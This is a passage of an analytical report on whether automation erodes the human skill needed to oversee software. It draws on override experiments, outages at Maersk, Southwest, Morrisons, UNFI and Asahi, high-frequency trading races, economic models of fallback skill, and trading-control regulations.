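A firm with results like the car-parts retailer's has an obvious reason to stop its staff from overriding the software. If the products concerned would earn $10 million a year under the software alone, a loss of 5.77% comes to $577,000 a year, which the firm can see in its accounts. Staff who can still judge for themselves are useful mainly when the software goes badly wrong, which may not happen for years. The experiments at Zalando and the car-parts retailer did not measure this benefit because they compared people with software in ordinary working conditions.

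Overriding is also one of the few times when staff still have to compare their own judgement with the software's. If a firm removes the option to override, staff lose that practice and their skill fades. The firm would prevent many bad overrides now but risk having nobody who can make a good one later. Staff who cannot change a decision also have less reason to examine it, so they may stop looking for faults.

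Poor overrides can also do lasting damage. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of pricing research, points out that an override changes the sales data the algorithm learns from. If a manager cuts a price that the algorithm would have kept, the firm learns how the product sells at the lower price but not at the higher one. A firm that wants its software to improve may therefore have another reason to limit overrides.

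Firms could block only the overrides that will probably fail. Zalando could use its profit forecast to identify them, and the car-parts retailer could let buyers overrule the tool only on new parts. This would probably earn more than blocking all overrides or none, but it would keep people in practice only where the software is weak. The buyers would gradually become less familiar with mature parts, which make up most of the range, and would struggle to notice if the software started making mistakes on them.

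A firm could also have staff keep recording what they would do while it followed the software most of the time. Zalando's first experiment did something similar, as category managers went on proposing discounts without knowing that the researchers were blocking some of them. It isn't clear that this would preserve staff's skill, because, as Bainbridge argued, people learn by acting and seeing what happens. If the firm carried out a random share of staff's decisions, they would get some of that feedback and the firm would find out how good their decisions were. Staff might still put less effort into decisions that the firm usually didn't carry out.

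Even frequent overriding gives people only part of the practice they need. Someone who changes a recommended order from 40 crates to 50 has practised judging the software's number, but not working out an order from scratch. A manager who has adjusted recommendations for ten years may not have done that in that time.

None of these studies measures skill over years. Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment lasted 12 months, and the ones at Alibaba and Zalando lasted about two weeks each. None compared people's unaided judgement before and after the software arrived, so we can't tell whether the car-parts buyers used to be better at judging mature parts or had never been good at it. The retailer could repeat the experiment every few years, but if the buyers' advantage on new parts shrank, that might only mean the software had improved. To detect a loss of skill, the retailer would also have to test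 the buyers without the software, as Gan and Gan propose.

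## What happens when logistics firms must work without their software?

Firms seldom test how well their staff can work without the software, but a cyberattack or a breakdown can force staff to do so. Everyone who relies on the system then has to manage without it on the same day, with no time to practise. An outage is therefore a natural but rough test of a firm's skill reserve, since skill is only one of the things that determine how much work gets done.

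Suppose a grocery warehouse normally ships 100,000 cases a day but only 40,000 when it has to work on paper. Its staff may have forgotten how to plan a picking round. There may also be too few of them for a slower method, or they may not know where anything is because the only record was in the system. Or the warehouse may never have shipped more than 40,000 cases a day before it had software.

Daily output figures would help separate these explanations. If the problem was missing data, output should jump once staff have counted the stock. If it was a shortage of people, output should rise when extra workers arrive. If it was lost skill, output should improve more slowly as people relearn the job, and long-serving staff should do better from the start. But firms usually publish only one or two numbers for a whole incident.

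Outages also mostly test whether a firm can keep operating. Ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays, is easy to notice once the screens stop working. A distributor can handle such an attack well and still be poor at noticing when a working system orders too much milk.

### Maersk, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the network of Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipper. It infected more than 60,000 PCs, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation* by Deloitte, the consultancy that helped with the repairs. Maersk kept control of its ships, but its booking, cargo-information and terminal-gate systems failed, according to BTW Media.

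Staff at Maersk's operations centre in Britain noticed that parts of the business had not started work when they should have, and that people elsewhere were suddenly logging off. Banks, a senior technology executive, checked for national holidays and unusual weather, then decided to shut down the whole network. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* reports that the shutdown took six to eight hours. The staff detected the problem because they knew what a normal day looked like, the kind of knowledge Bainbridge worried operators would lose.

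For the next ten days Maersk worked by hand with "no IT", its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum the following January (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). A ship carrying 10,000 to 20,000 containers was docking somewhere every 15 minutes. Staff still processed 80% of the usual volume, according to SecurityWeek, and the attack cost the company $250 million to $300 million. CIO Dive quotes Snabe as saying there was "a 20% drop in volume", which is probably the same estimate.

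If the 80% figure is right, Maersk had many people who could run a shipping line without computers. But it isn't clear what Snabe counted as volume. Containers already at sea would have reached the next port even without the booking system, so staff may have handled much less than 80% of new business. The ten-day figure also slightly understates the recovery time. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in those ten days, but Deloitte says rebuilding all its technology took five weeks, with help from more than 130 Deloitte staff.

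### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest's disruption began with a winter storm rather than an attack on its software. The storm disrupted airlines across the United States, and Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation. WPR reported that other airlines recovered sooner from the same storm.

Crew scheduling seems to explain much of the difference. When an airline cancels a flight, its pilots and cabin crew end up in the wrong city for their next one, and somebody has to find out where they are and which flights they can legally work. BTW Media treats the weather as the trigger and crew scheduling as a large part of what followed, but notes that the public record doesn't support blaming a single software bug.

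The official findings don't settle whether Southwest's schedulers had lost the ability to do this work by hand. The US Department of Transportation's consumer-protection case was mainly about how the airline treated its passengers. It found, for example, that Southwest had not properly told more than a million people about delays and cancellations. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* attributes this to staffing and automated messaging that could not cope with the scale of the failure. The department also closed an investigation into Southwest's holiday schedule as part of the settlement.

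Southwest agreed to a $140 million penalty, on top of about $600 million in refunds and reimbursements, according to Good Morning America. It owed the Treasury only $35 million of the penalty and received credit for the rest for compensating passengers. The airline disputed many of the findings and cited the storm, Fortune (2023) reported. It has since invested over $1 billion in its operations, including crew operations, according to the US Department of Transportation (2025).

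That spending suggests Southwest saw a weakness in its systems, though it doesn't rule out that its staff were also a weakness. The schedulers may never have rebuilt a network of that size by hand. If so, their failure to do it in a blizzard isn't evidence that they had lost a skill.

### Blue Yonder's customers, November 2024

On 21 November 2024, ransomware disabled servers that Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, used to run programs for its customers. Starbucks, one of those customers, used the software to schedule shifts and record hours in North America. Its stores went back to pen and paper, and the chain worked out pay by hand, according to Fortune (2024). The outage affected around 11,000 stores and caused some payroll problems, according to ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack*. The fallback was still fairly easy,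 because each manager only had to write the rota for one café.

The British supermarket chain Morrisons had a much harder time. It lost the warehouse management systems for fresh food, produce and bread at seven sites. A million cases were on the warehouse floors, and another half a million were on suppliers' lorries waiting to come in. Its logistics director, Ross Eggleton, wrote "No contingency, system wise paralysed" in a LinkedIn post reproduced in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024).

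On the first day, staff drew up picking sheets and went "back to the 90's", as Eggleton put it. On the second, they got the sites back on schedule and divided the available stock among the stores. On the third, they counted everything in the depots. Meanwhile, a team was building a new copy of the warehouse system on Morrisons' own servers. It went live at the first site on day four, and the team converted the other sites one a night, finishing by day ten. Staff also recounted the affected products in all 500 stores.

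"No contingency" comes closer than anything else in these cases to an admission that a firm had no manual process left. But a Morrisons spokesperson said at the time that the company was operating on its backup systems, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). The two statements are consistent if the "backup" was the set of picking sheets that staff had just invented. Morrisons seems to have lacked a prepared fallback more than skill, because its staff still knew enough about how a warehouse works to devise a paper system in a day and run seven sites on it the next.

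Morrisons also lacked stock data. Its chief executive, Rami Baitieh, said the company couldn't see its stock for several days, according to Tech Monitor, which also reports slower sales growth over Christmas. Even experienced pickers can't do much with a paper list that is wrong. In the first three days, a recent printout of what was on each shelf might have helped Morrisons more than any amount of earlier practice.

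Eggleton was praising his team, so he probably made the events sound more orderly than they were. Suppliers said they couldn't make deliveries, and Morrisons warned its wholesale and convenience customers that availability could fall to 60% on some lines, according to Warehouse Automation's *Blue Yonder Ransomware Attack Disrupts UK Supply Chains*. Sainsbury's, a rival chain that also used Blue Yonder, said only that it had put contingency processes in place to keep supplies moving, which isn't enough information to judge its staff.

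### United Natural Foods, June 2025

United Natural Foods (UNFI) supplies about 30,000 grocery stores in North America and is the main distributor for Whole Foods. It noticed unusual activity on its network on 5 June 2025, and by the following evening it knew enough to shut it all down, according to Claims Journal (2025). The shutdown disabled everything from ordering to shipping.

A forklift operator told the same reporters about being sent home that Friday. The systems were down, so managers had been unable to phone staff to tell them not to come in. Some drivers returned on Sunday and used pen and paper to prepare shipments for when UNFI could fill orders again. For at least two days, some workers who could still move pallets were at home or waiting for instructions.

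UNFI's chief executive, Sandy Douglas, said that the company had introduced workarounds "pursuant to our business continuity plans", according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Delivers Solid Quarter of Sales Growth*. It filled orders on a limited basis, depending on which technology platform the customer used, and other wholesalers helped keep some of its customers stocked. On an earnings call, Douglas declined to tell CyberScoop and others what percentage of normal operations UNFI was managing.

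UNFI restored its main ordering platform within ten days, and CyberScoop reported that core systems and normal capacity were back within three weeks. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) gives an annual forecast that works out to about $87 million in sales on an average day. UNFI expected to lose $350–400 million, or a little over four days' sales. By a rough estimate, it kept about 80% of its business if it lost those sales evenly over the three weeks. If it lost them all in the first ten days, it kept between 50% and 60% in that period.

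The attack also cost $65–75 million before tax, including $20 million for extra labour, spoilage and the inefficiency of manual work. UNFI expected insurance to cover most of its losses, according to SecurityWeek's *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack*. A finance director may conclude from those figures that insurance is cheaper than keeping hundreds of people in practice with paper picking lists. Insurance doesn't prevent shortages of products such as ice cream, but shoppers bear the consequences.

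### Asahi, September 2025

Ransomware struck Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, on 29 September 2025. It did not directly affect the production systems, but many breweries had to stop because the company couldn't process or ship orders, according to Drinks Intel. Staff began taking orders by hand on 1 October, visiting customers, answering the phone and using fax machines and spreadsheets. Kenji Hamada, the president of the Japanese business, said that Asahi had gone back to the Showa era, which ended in 1989, according to Newsweek's *Is beer the answer to AI cyberattacks?* (2026).

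Reports differ widely on how much beer Asahi delivered after the cyberattack. Early on, one wholesaler was receiving 10–20% of his normal amount, according to the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*. In November, an Asahi spokesperson put shipments at 10% of normal (Insurance Journal, 2025). Yet Asahi's October beer revenue was over 90% of the previous year's, according to *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025).

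According to Best, Asahi was shipping only about 10% of its usual range of beer products and had concentrated on big sellers such as Super Dry. That probably explains the gap, as the spokesperson's 10% may well have referred to the range and not the quantity. The other divisions did worse. Soft-drink revenue was around 60% of the previous year's, rising to 80% in the last week of the month, and food revenue fell by more than 20%.

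Asahi, which has about 40% of the Japanese beer market, kept most of its beer revenue with faxes and spreadsheets. It did this by dropping nearly all of its product variety. Morrisons also simplified the job by dividing its available stock among stores instead of filling each store's order. Manual fallbacks tend to be slower and simpler than the automated work they replace, and much of the skill lies in knowing what to drop. Someone has to decide, for example, to prioritize Super Dry over a seasonal gift pack, or baby food over snacks.

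Asahi restored electronic ordering in December and normal logistics in February 2026. This slow recovery is weak evidence of how skilled its staff were at manual work, because the company restored systems cautiously to avoid infecting its business partners, according to inside.beer's *Japan*, and it had a patchwork of old software from years of acquisitions. Damage totaled just under ¥40 billion, about half of it from lost sales, according to 生田 (2026), in *〈あの時アサヒに何が〉400億円サイバー被害の教訓*, an interview with the group's chief executive.

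Asahi's fallback also depended on its customers, who needed a fax machine or at least time to receive a visitor. Even staff who remember how to take orders by fax cannot do so if shops no longer have the machines. Newsweek cites a survey in which the share of Japanese respondents who used fax at work fell from 49.7% in the 2020 financial year to 37.9% in 2025.

### Had anyone forgotten the manual process?

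The table lists which part of oversight capacity failed or came under most strain in each case. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, and in most cases the firm has not confirmed it.

| Firm | Part under strain | What got through | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Intervening, carrying on | About 80% of volume | Lost computers and cargo data |
| Southwest | Carrying on | 16,900 flights cancelled | Too many changes at once, too few staff to help passengers |
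| Starbucks | Carrying on | Rotas and pay, by hand | Slow payroll calculations |
| Morrisons | Carrying on | As little as 60% availability on some lines | No prepared fallback, no stock data |
| Sainsbury's | Carrying on | Unknown | Unknown |
| UNFI | Diagnosing, carrying on | Perhaps 50–80% of sales | Network shut down, staff hard to reach |
| Asahi | Carrying on | Over 90% of beer revenue, 60% of soft drinks | Too many products to order by hand |

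Skill erosion doesn't appear in the last column because nobody quoted on these outages describes it. Eggleton, Hamada, Douglas and the forklift operator all talk about working by hand, but none mentions colleagues who no longer knew how. They also don't credit long-serving staff with rescuing the operation, although one would expect a few such stories if only older staff still knew the manual process.

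This is weak evidence that the skill was intact. Most of these accounts come from executives, who would rather talk about hackers and teamwork than about skills their staff had lost. Interviews with shift supervisors or the firms' internal reviews would be better evidence. At AccComp, the accounting firm, researchers discovered the loss of skill only because they happened to be interviewing the staff.

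Hamada's joke and Eggleton's "90's" suggest that somebody remembered the old methods. A person who joined Asahi at 22 in the last year of the Showa era was about 58 when the ransomware struck. If the company was relying on people like that, it will have far fewer of them in ten years. But a younger employee could probably learn in a morning to take orders by phone and type them into a spreadsheet. A planner's sense of which customers can wait and how much beer people in Osaka drink in December would be harder to replace.

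The outages therefore fit two different explanations. Logistics work may be robust, because picking and loading are still physical jobs that people do every day and the paperwork is easy to relearn. Or these firms may be relying on their older employees' experience, as Bainbridge feared. A second long outage at the same firm a decade later would help show which is right, particularly if the older planners had retired by then.

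### When the knowledge to repair the software belongs to a vendor

A firm that can keep working during an outage may still be unable to end it. Firms that write their own warehouse software employ people who can repair it, but firms that rent it often don't and have to wait for the vendor. AccComp had the same difficulty on a small scale when it needed its old vendor's consultants to correct its accounts. Trading firms that use other companies' algorithms may face it too.

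Renting software can make sense. Blue Yonder had more than 3,000 clients, according to teiss, and a company with that many should see far more faults than one supermarket's IT department. Most of its clients probably couldn't afford equally good engineers.

When one retailer's own system fails, the vendor can send its best people, but when the vendor's servers fail, thousands of clients may need the same engineers at once, and the clients can't do much to speed up the repair. In October 2026, ransomware at the Japanese cloud provider IDC Frontier disrupted 495 clients, including Nissui Logistics and the authorities in Ibaraki, according to Kommersant (2026). A warehouse manager at one of those clients could have been excellent at running a shift on paper and still had no influence over how long the outage lasted.

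A shared vendor also makes it harder for customers to buy from somebody else during an outage, a safeguard that worked well at UNFI and Asahi. Other wholesalers helped supply UNFI's stores, and the rival brewer Kirin's beer sales rose 19% in October 2025 while Asahi was struggling. The Blue Yonder attack disrupted Morrisons and Sainsbury's in the same week. Tesco was also a client, so a broader failure could have left three large British supermarket chains short of food at the same time.

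Morrisons left the queue by setting up the warehouse system on its own servers. This required people who knew how to configure the software for each site, and Morrisons evidently had them or could find them quickly. Configuring a warehouse system takes less skill than writing one, and keeping that skill in-house costs much less. But a firm's staff have no reason to learn it if the vendor handles every configuration change.

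## Did competition make firms give up the skill?

A supermarket that leaves the configuration of its warehouse software to a vendor saves money every year and sees the drawback only in an outage. Most oversight skill has the same problem, because practice takes paid hours now, while serious failures are rare and customers, insurers and other traders bear part of the damage. If buyers can't tell which firms are well prepared, a firm that pays experts to stand by may lose business to a rival that doesn't, and may then have to let its experts go too.

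The argument that competition made firms give up the skill implies that they would have kept it with weaker rivals or none. This is a stronger claim than that firms like to save money.

### Two distributors and a team of planners

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Two grocery distributors, North and South, each spend £200,000 a year to keep a team of planners in practice at running a warehouse without its software. The software fails badly about once in 20 years. When it does, a distributor without a practised team loses £4.8 million more than one with a team, an average of £240,000 a year. The team therefore saves slightly more than it costs, so a distributor with no rivals would keep it.

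South then moves the £200,000 from practice to faster deliveries. Shops notice the extra speed but can't see how well the planners would cope in an outage, so shops that buy 3 million cases a year switch from North to South. At a profit of 10p a case, South gains £300,000 a year, which is more than the £240,000 of protection it has given up. North can keep its team and lose the £300,000, or it can copy South, win the shops back and lose only the protection.

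The table shows how each distributor's average yearly profit changes compared with both keeping their teams.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Only South switches | −£300,000 | +£60,000 |
| Both switch | −£240,000 | −£240,000 |

Each distributor earns more by switching, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had switched. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

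Fairly small changes to the example undo the result. A supermarket chain that demanded proof of a working fallback, and paid extra for it, could make the team worth keeping. A shared vendor could do the same, because if one outage disabled both distributors, only one with a practised team could take over the other's customers. North would keep its team if it expected more than £1.2 million of extra profit from each such outage.

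A distributor without rivals can also have reason to drop the team. If shops bore half of the £4.8 million loss, the team would be worth only £120,000 a year to the distributor, which would then drop it. So the fact that a real firm has dropped its team is not in itself evidence of competition.

### A race lasting millionths of a second

The best evidence that firms had to automate to compete comes from trading. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500 rises in Chicago. Funds that track the same index should then cost more too, but market makers' old quotes remain on other exchanges for a moment. The market makers try to cancel those quotes while other firms try to buy at the old price. Each exchange handles messages one at a time, so the outcome depends on whose message arrives first.

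Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed this contest on the design of the exchanges. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has equally fast machines, only one gets the profit, so each has a reason to spend money to become slightly faster. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and execute them together at a single price, for example every tenth of a second, so that arriving a microsecond (a millionth of a second) earlier would rarely matter.

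These races were hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used an exchange's own message records, which include these orders. The data in their 2021 working paper cover the shares of 350 large companies on the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. Each stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading in these stocks. The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that some $5 billion a year was at stake in stock markets worldwide.

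Six firms won 82% of the races. Firms outside this group provided 58% of the quotes that racers traded against but made only about 20% of the racing trades, so slower firms regularly lost money to faster ones. A person who needed even half a second to cancel a quote would lose nearly every time. Competition therefore probably forced firms that quoted prices in these stocks to leave the quoting to software.

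Competition did not necessarily force firms to give up oversight. Having an experienced person watch the firm's positions, with the power to stop the system, doesn't slow down any orders, and a leading firm could easily afford the salary. If the six leading firms won equal shares, each would win about 7,300 FTSE 100 races a day, worth about £15,000 before costs. A supervisor on an assumed salary of £200,000 a year would then cost about 14 days' winnings on one exchange. For a firm that won only 1% of the races, the same salary would use up about nine months' winnings. Competition may well have made oversight hard for small firms to afford, but this is based on a rough calculation, and Aquilina and colleagues did not measure it.

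The leading firms spent heavily on skilled people. Aquilina and colleagues list what competing on speed requires, including microwave links and space on exchange roofs, and suggest that "high-quality human capital" may matter most. Firms might have hired them to make their systems faster rather than safer, but anyone who can speed up an order router presumably understands it well enough to help when it breaks.

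The dates don't fit the competition argument very well either. Software had already replaced most floor traders by 2015, so a race measured in microseconds can't have caused the change, although an earlier, slower race may have contributed. Ending the race would not have brought manual trading back, because a tenth of a second is still far too short for a person to revise a quote.

### What the race did to checks on orders

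Competition for speed reduced some of the automatic checks on orders, because a pre-trade control delays each order while it examines it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 technology vendors, brokers, trading firms and exchange staff about their controls. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), its report, found that most of the trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies than on others, which they said they did to reduce delay. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check a customer's order, which gave them a reason to check less.

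Runaway algorithms were more common than the researchers had expected. Two-thirds of the firms trading their own money, two of the four brokers and every exchange had experienced at least one. One firm added more pre-trade checks after its first, then had a second because of a bug that someone introduced while fixing the first. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes, so the interviews don't show that missing checks were usually to blame.

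Trading firms could also avoid a broker's checks through "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no pre-trade control. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the SEC rule that banned the practice, cites an estimate that it accounted for 38% of daily trading in US shares. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, but the SEC warned that without a ban they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it.

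That is almost exactly the competition argument, but the SEC was justifying its own rule, and it described what might happen rather than a broker that had given in. The brokers who refused also show that a firm could hold out, at least for a while. The Chicago Fed's interviews are stronger evidence, because firms admitted to cutting checks to gain speed. Firms at every level also said they wanted regulators to set and enforce standards. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would want this, because they would accept slower orders if their rivals had to as well. But these firms may simply have wanted someone else to be responsible.

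None of this shows that staff became less skilled. If anything, a firm with fewer automatic checks depends more on people to notice a fault, and people are slow. In the SEC's example, an algorithm wrongly sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If someone notices after two minutes, it has already sent $720 million of orders.

The Chicago Fed describes one kind of human checking that disappeared with automation. Until the early 2000s, people took most orders by telephone, wrote them down and passed them on for execution and settlement. At each step, someone who knew the current price could notice that an order looked wrong. Firms got this checking free because people had to handle the orders anyway. Once software handled them, firms had to pay separately for a person to check them. That makes human checking an easy thing to cut when a firm wants to reduce costs, whether or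 not it has rivals.

### How a better checker lowers the value of skill

Even a firm with no rivals may let a skill go. This happens in Gan and Gan's model, where an organisation weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors.

The result depends on one inequality:

∂²m_w / ∂K ∂G_w > 0

Here m_w is the chance of missing an error while the checker works, K is the amount of human skill, and G_w is the precision of the working checker. Extra skill always reduces misses, but the inequality means it reduces them less when the checker is more precise, because a precise checker leaves few errors for a skilled person to catch. The last unit of skill at the old level of training is then no longer worth its cost, so the organisation pays for less.

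In Gan and Gan's example, the first unit of skill raises detection by about 11 percentage points with the weakest of the three checkers and by only about a quarter of a point with the best. If the checker fails completely, that unit adds 17 points, but the organisation gives failures less weight because they are rare in the example.

The table shows what each organisation has chosen after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

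| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Errors detected when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Neither competition nor complacency plays a part in these choices. The organisation bears all the harm from its errors and still lets most of the skill go, which is the right choice by its own standard. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. The organisation with the best checker does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other.

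The organisation with the best checker recovers most of its detection ability within ten periods because it starts retraining people as soon as the checker fails. How much that helps depends on its business. A warehouse might tolerate a week of poor detection, but a trading firm could go bankrupt before the first training session.

Gan and Gan also work out how much skill an organisation must hold at the start if retraining takes time. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 throughout an interruption, keeps 90% of its skill from one period to the next, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the interruption begins. It must get through the current period and the next three on the skill it already has. If it starts with K, it has K × 0.9³ = 0.729K by the last of these, so it needs

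K ≥ 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.372

An organisation that starts with exactly enough skill therefore falls short by the second day. With a delay of eight periods, the required stock of skill rises to 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09. Less is needed if working by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice, which seems likely in a warehouse.

The inequality doesn't always hold, because some tools make an expert more valuable, for example by finding odd cases that only an expert can interpret. In Gan and Gan's detection model, the inequality holds whenever people are allowed to wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound cases. With a stricter limit, a better checker can raise the value of skill if the organisation is still missing more than half of the errors. The percentages in the example come from invented inputs and don't predict what any real firm would detect.

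### Where rivals could come in

Gan and Gan's model has only one organisation, so its implications for the competition argument have to be inferred. Rivals could plausibly change two of the model's inputs, the share of the harm that a firm bears and the cost of practice.

With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and detects 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. Competition could reduce a firm's share of the harm by keeping its profits low, which leaves it little capital to lose. If a firm with $50 million of capital causes $200 million of damage, other people may bear three-quarters of it. But a monopoly can also leave its customers with the damage, perhaps more easily, because they have nobody else to buy from.

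Practice costs more if slower work also drives customers away. A warehouse that runs one shift a month on paper loses some output that day, and may also lose a contract if a rival delivers on time. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, the organisation with the best checker would have to spend about 15% more to be sure of detecting half of all errors in any interruption. A rival that spent nothing on this would have an advantage. But the 15% applies only to the combined cost of training, practice and missed errors, and for a food distributor that might come to a fraction of a penny a case. It is uncertain whether customers would leave over that.

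### Competition for staff

Firms also compete for workers, and this could affect skill differently. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI usually does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. Keeping a worker involved lowers output today but builds skill for when the AI fails.

The involvement needed just to stop a worker's skill from declining is

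h = γ / (φπ + γ)

where h is the share of the work that goes through the worker, π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. With the rates from one of their examples (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the worker has to take part in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. The more reliable the AI is, the less practice its failures provide, so the firm has to provide more.

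By contrast, Singh and colleagues find that a single firm, with no rival to hire its workers, tends to involve them less as it expects fewer failures, and at best leaves their involvement unchanged. Gan and Gan also find that a firm can run down its skill without competition. The two papers disagree about the effect of a better AI. For Singh and colleagues' single firm, only the AI's reliability matters, because a worker's skill is useful only when the AI fails. In Gan and Gan's model, people also catch errors while the checker works, so a more accurate checker makes them less useful even if it fails just as often.

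Singh and colleagues then add a second, identical firm. Both pay the same wage for the same skill, so workers choose between them partly by how much each job will teach. A firm that trains people may lose them to its rival, which makes training a worse investment, but a job that builds skill also attracts good staff. When workers care little about what a job will teach them, the risk of losing trained staff outweighs the benefit to recruitment, and both firms invest less than the single firm would. When workers care a lot, firms may invest more, and they shift their effort from the least skilled workers to the most skilled. One firm can also end up training people whom the other then hires.

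Firms in this model compete for staff, not customers, so it can't settle whether price competition destroys skill. It does show that "competition" is too vague a cause, because some kinds might protect skill. Equal pay for equal skill probably describes warehouses better than trading firms, which can offer large bonuses. However, Singh and colleagues report that their main results also held in a numerical version with bonuses.

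Competition for staff led some trading firms to hide parts of their code from their own traders. This reduced what the traders knew, but it is not an example of skill erosion.

### Other reasons to let skill go

Most of the automation in warehouses and shops would have made sense for a firm with no rivals. A monopoly would also have wanted the savings Amazon's planners expected from their staffing software. Competition might make a firm cut sooner or deeper, but showing this would require knowing what the firm would have done without rivals.

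Labour shortages can also cause a loss of skill that looks like the result of competition. If a distributor can't find enough planners, it buys planning software, and a few years later nobody there knows how to plan by hand. The order of events helps to tell the two causes apart. A shortage leaves vacancies unfilled before the firm buys the software, whereas a firm that automates to match a cheaper rival is more likely to make people redundant afterwards.

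An industry that goes through many mergers could lose a lot of skill even as competition weakens. When two distributors merge, the new company usually doesn't need two warehouse systems or two planning teams. It closes one of each, and the people who knew the discarded system leave. This loss of skill seems likely, but nobody has measured it in these industries. Even without a merger, managers may want fewer systems to maintain. The accounting firm AccComp, for example, moved everything to one platform and then discovered that its staff had forgotten some of their skills.

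Firms may also have automated because software was better at the work. Aquilina and colleagues note that moving from human to electronic trading clearly reduced trading costs, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the race for speed was still much slower. The later race for microseconds looks much more wasteful, since they estimate that ending it would cut investors' cost of trading by a further 17%. A sensible planner with no rivals would therefore probably have automated trading too, but would not have paid for microwave towers to gain a few microseconds. In warehouses and shops, software beat experienced buyers on most car parts, and a firm can reasonably stop practising a task that its staff do worse than software.

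These causes overlap too much to separate their effects precisely. Competition is most convincing as an explanation where speed decides who profits, as in quoting prices and checking orders before they are sent. For warehouse planning and stock control, the ordinary wish to save money explains most of the record equally well. There is no documented case in either industry of a firm that knew it was losing a useful oversight skill, wanted to keep it, and gave it up because a rival had.

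### Did monopolies and public bodies keep more skill?

If competition destroys oversight skill, organisations without rivals should have more of it. At first sight they do, since the high-reliability organisations that Min and Borch discuss are mostly public bodies with few or no rivals.

But researchers chose these organisations because they had few accidents, so their record is weak evidence about public bodies in general. Many also do work in which a mistake can kill hundreds of people, and some must follow strict rules on practising skills. A state-owned food warehouse without that danger or those rules might be as badly prepared as a private one. A monopoly can also become careless because its customers can't leave.

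Tyler Capital was cautious despite having many rivals, possibly because its owners' own money was at stake. If so, who bears the loss may matter more than how many competitors a firm has. Gan and Gan's model would also predict this, but one cautious firm isn't enough to establish it.

The stronger obligations that Min and Borch propose for market makers could also give firms a reason to stay able to trade in a crisis, whether or not they had rivals. But the exchange would have to check that the firms could do so. When the New York Stock Exchange's specialists had a similar duty, people worried that some were neglecting it or using their position for their own benefit.

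## Have rules and drills kept oversight skill in firms?

A rule requiring every distributor to keep a practised team of planners would have solved the problem of the two invented distributors, North and South, because neither could have won customers by cutting practice. But such a rule works only if somebody can check that the skill exists. A regulator can check fairly easily whether a trading firm limits the size of its orders, but much less easily whether the staff would notice if that limit stopped working. The main trading rules set precise requirements for software but are rather vague about what they require of people.

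### What the trading rules demand of staff

The US market access rule of 2010, which ended "naked" access, covers brokers and dealers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires their controls to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer can't loosen them. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately. Once a year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place.

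The rule doesn't set out what the surveillance staff must be able to do with those reports. An older rule printed just before it, for dealers in privately negotiated derivatives, does require managers to check that people "with appropriate expertise" are running the risk monitoring. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that supervises US brokers, asks firms how they train traders to request a temporary change to a credit limit. It also asks whether they test their controls and use the results in the chief executive's certification. Training in how to request a change might have helped the Citigroup traders who changed a limit without knowing that they needed approval, but it doesn't teach people to judge whether the new limit is sensible.

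The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. It requires a firm to have a kill switch, monitor its trading in real time, and employ enough people who understand its algorithms, its strategies and how to test them. The firm must also specify the skills these people need, train them continuously and evaluate them regularly.

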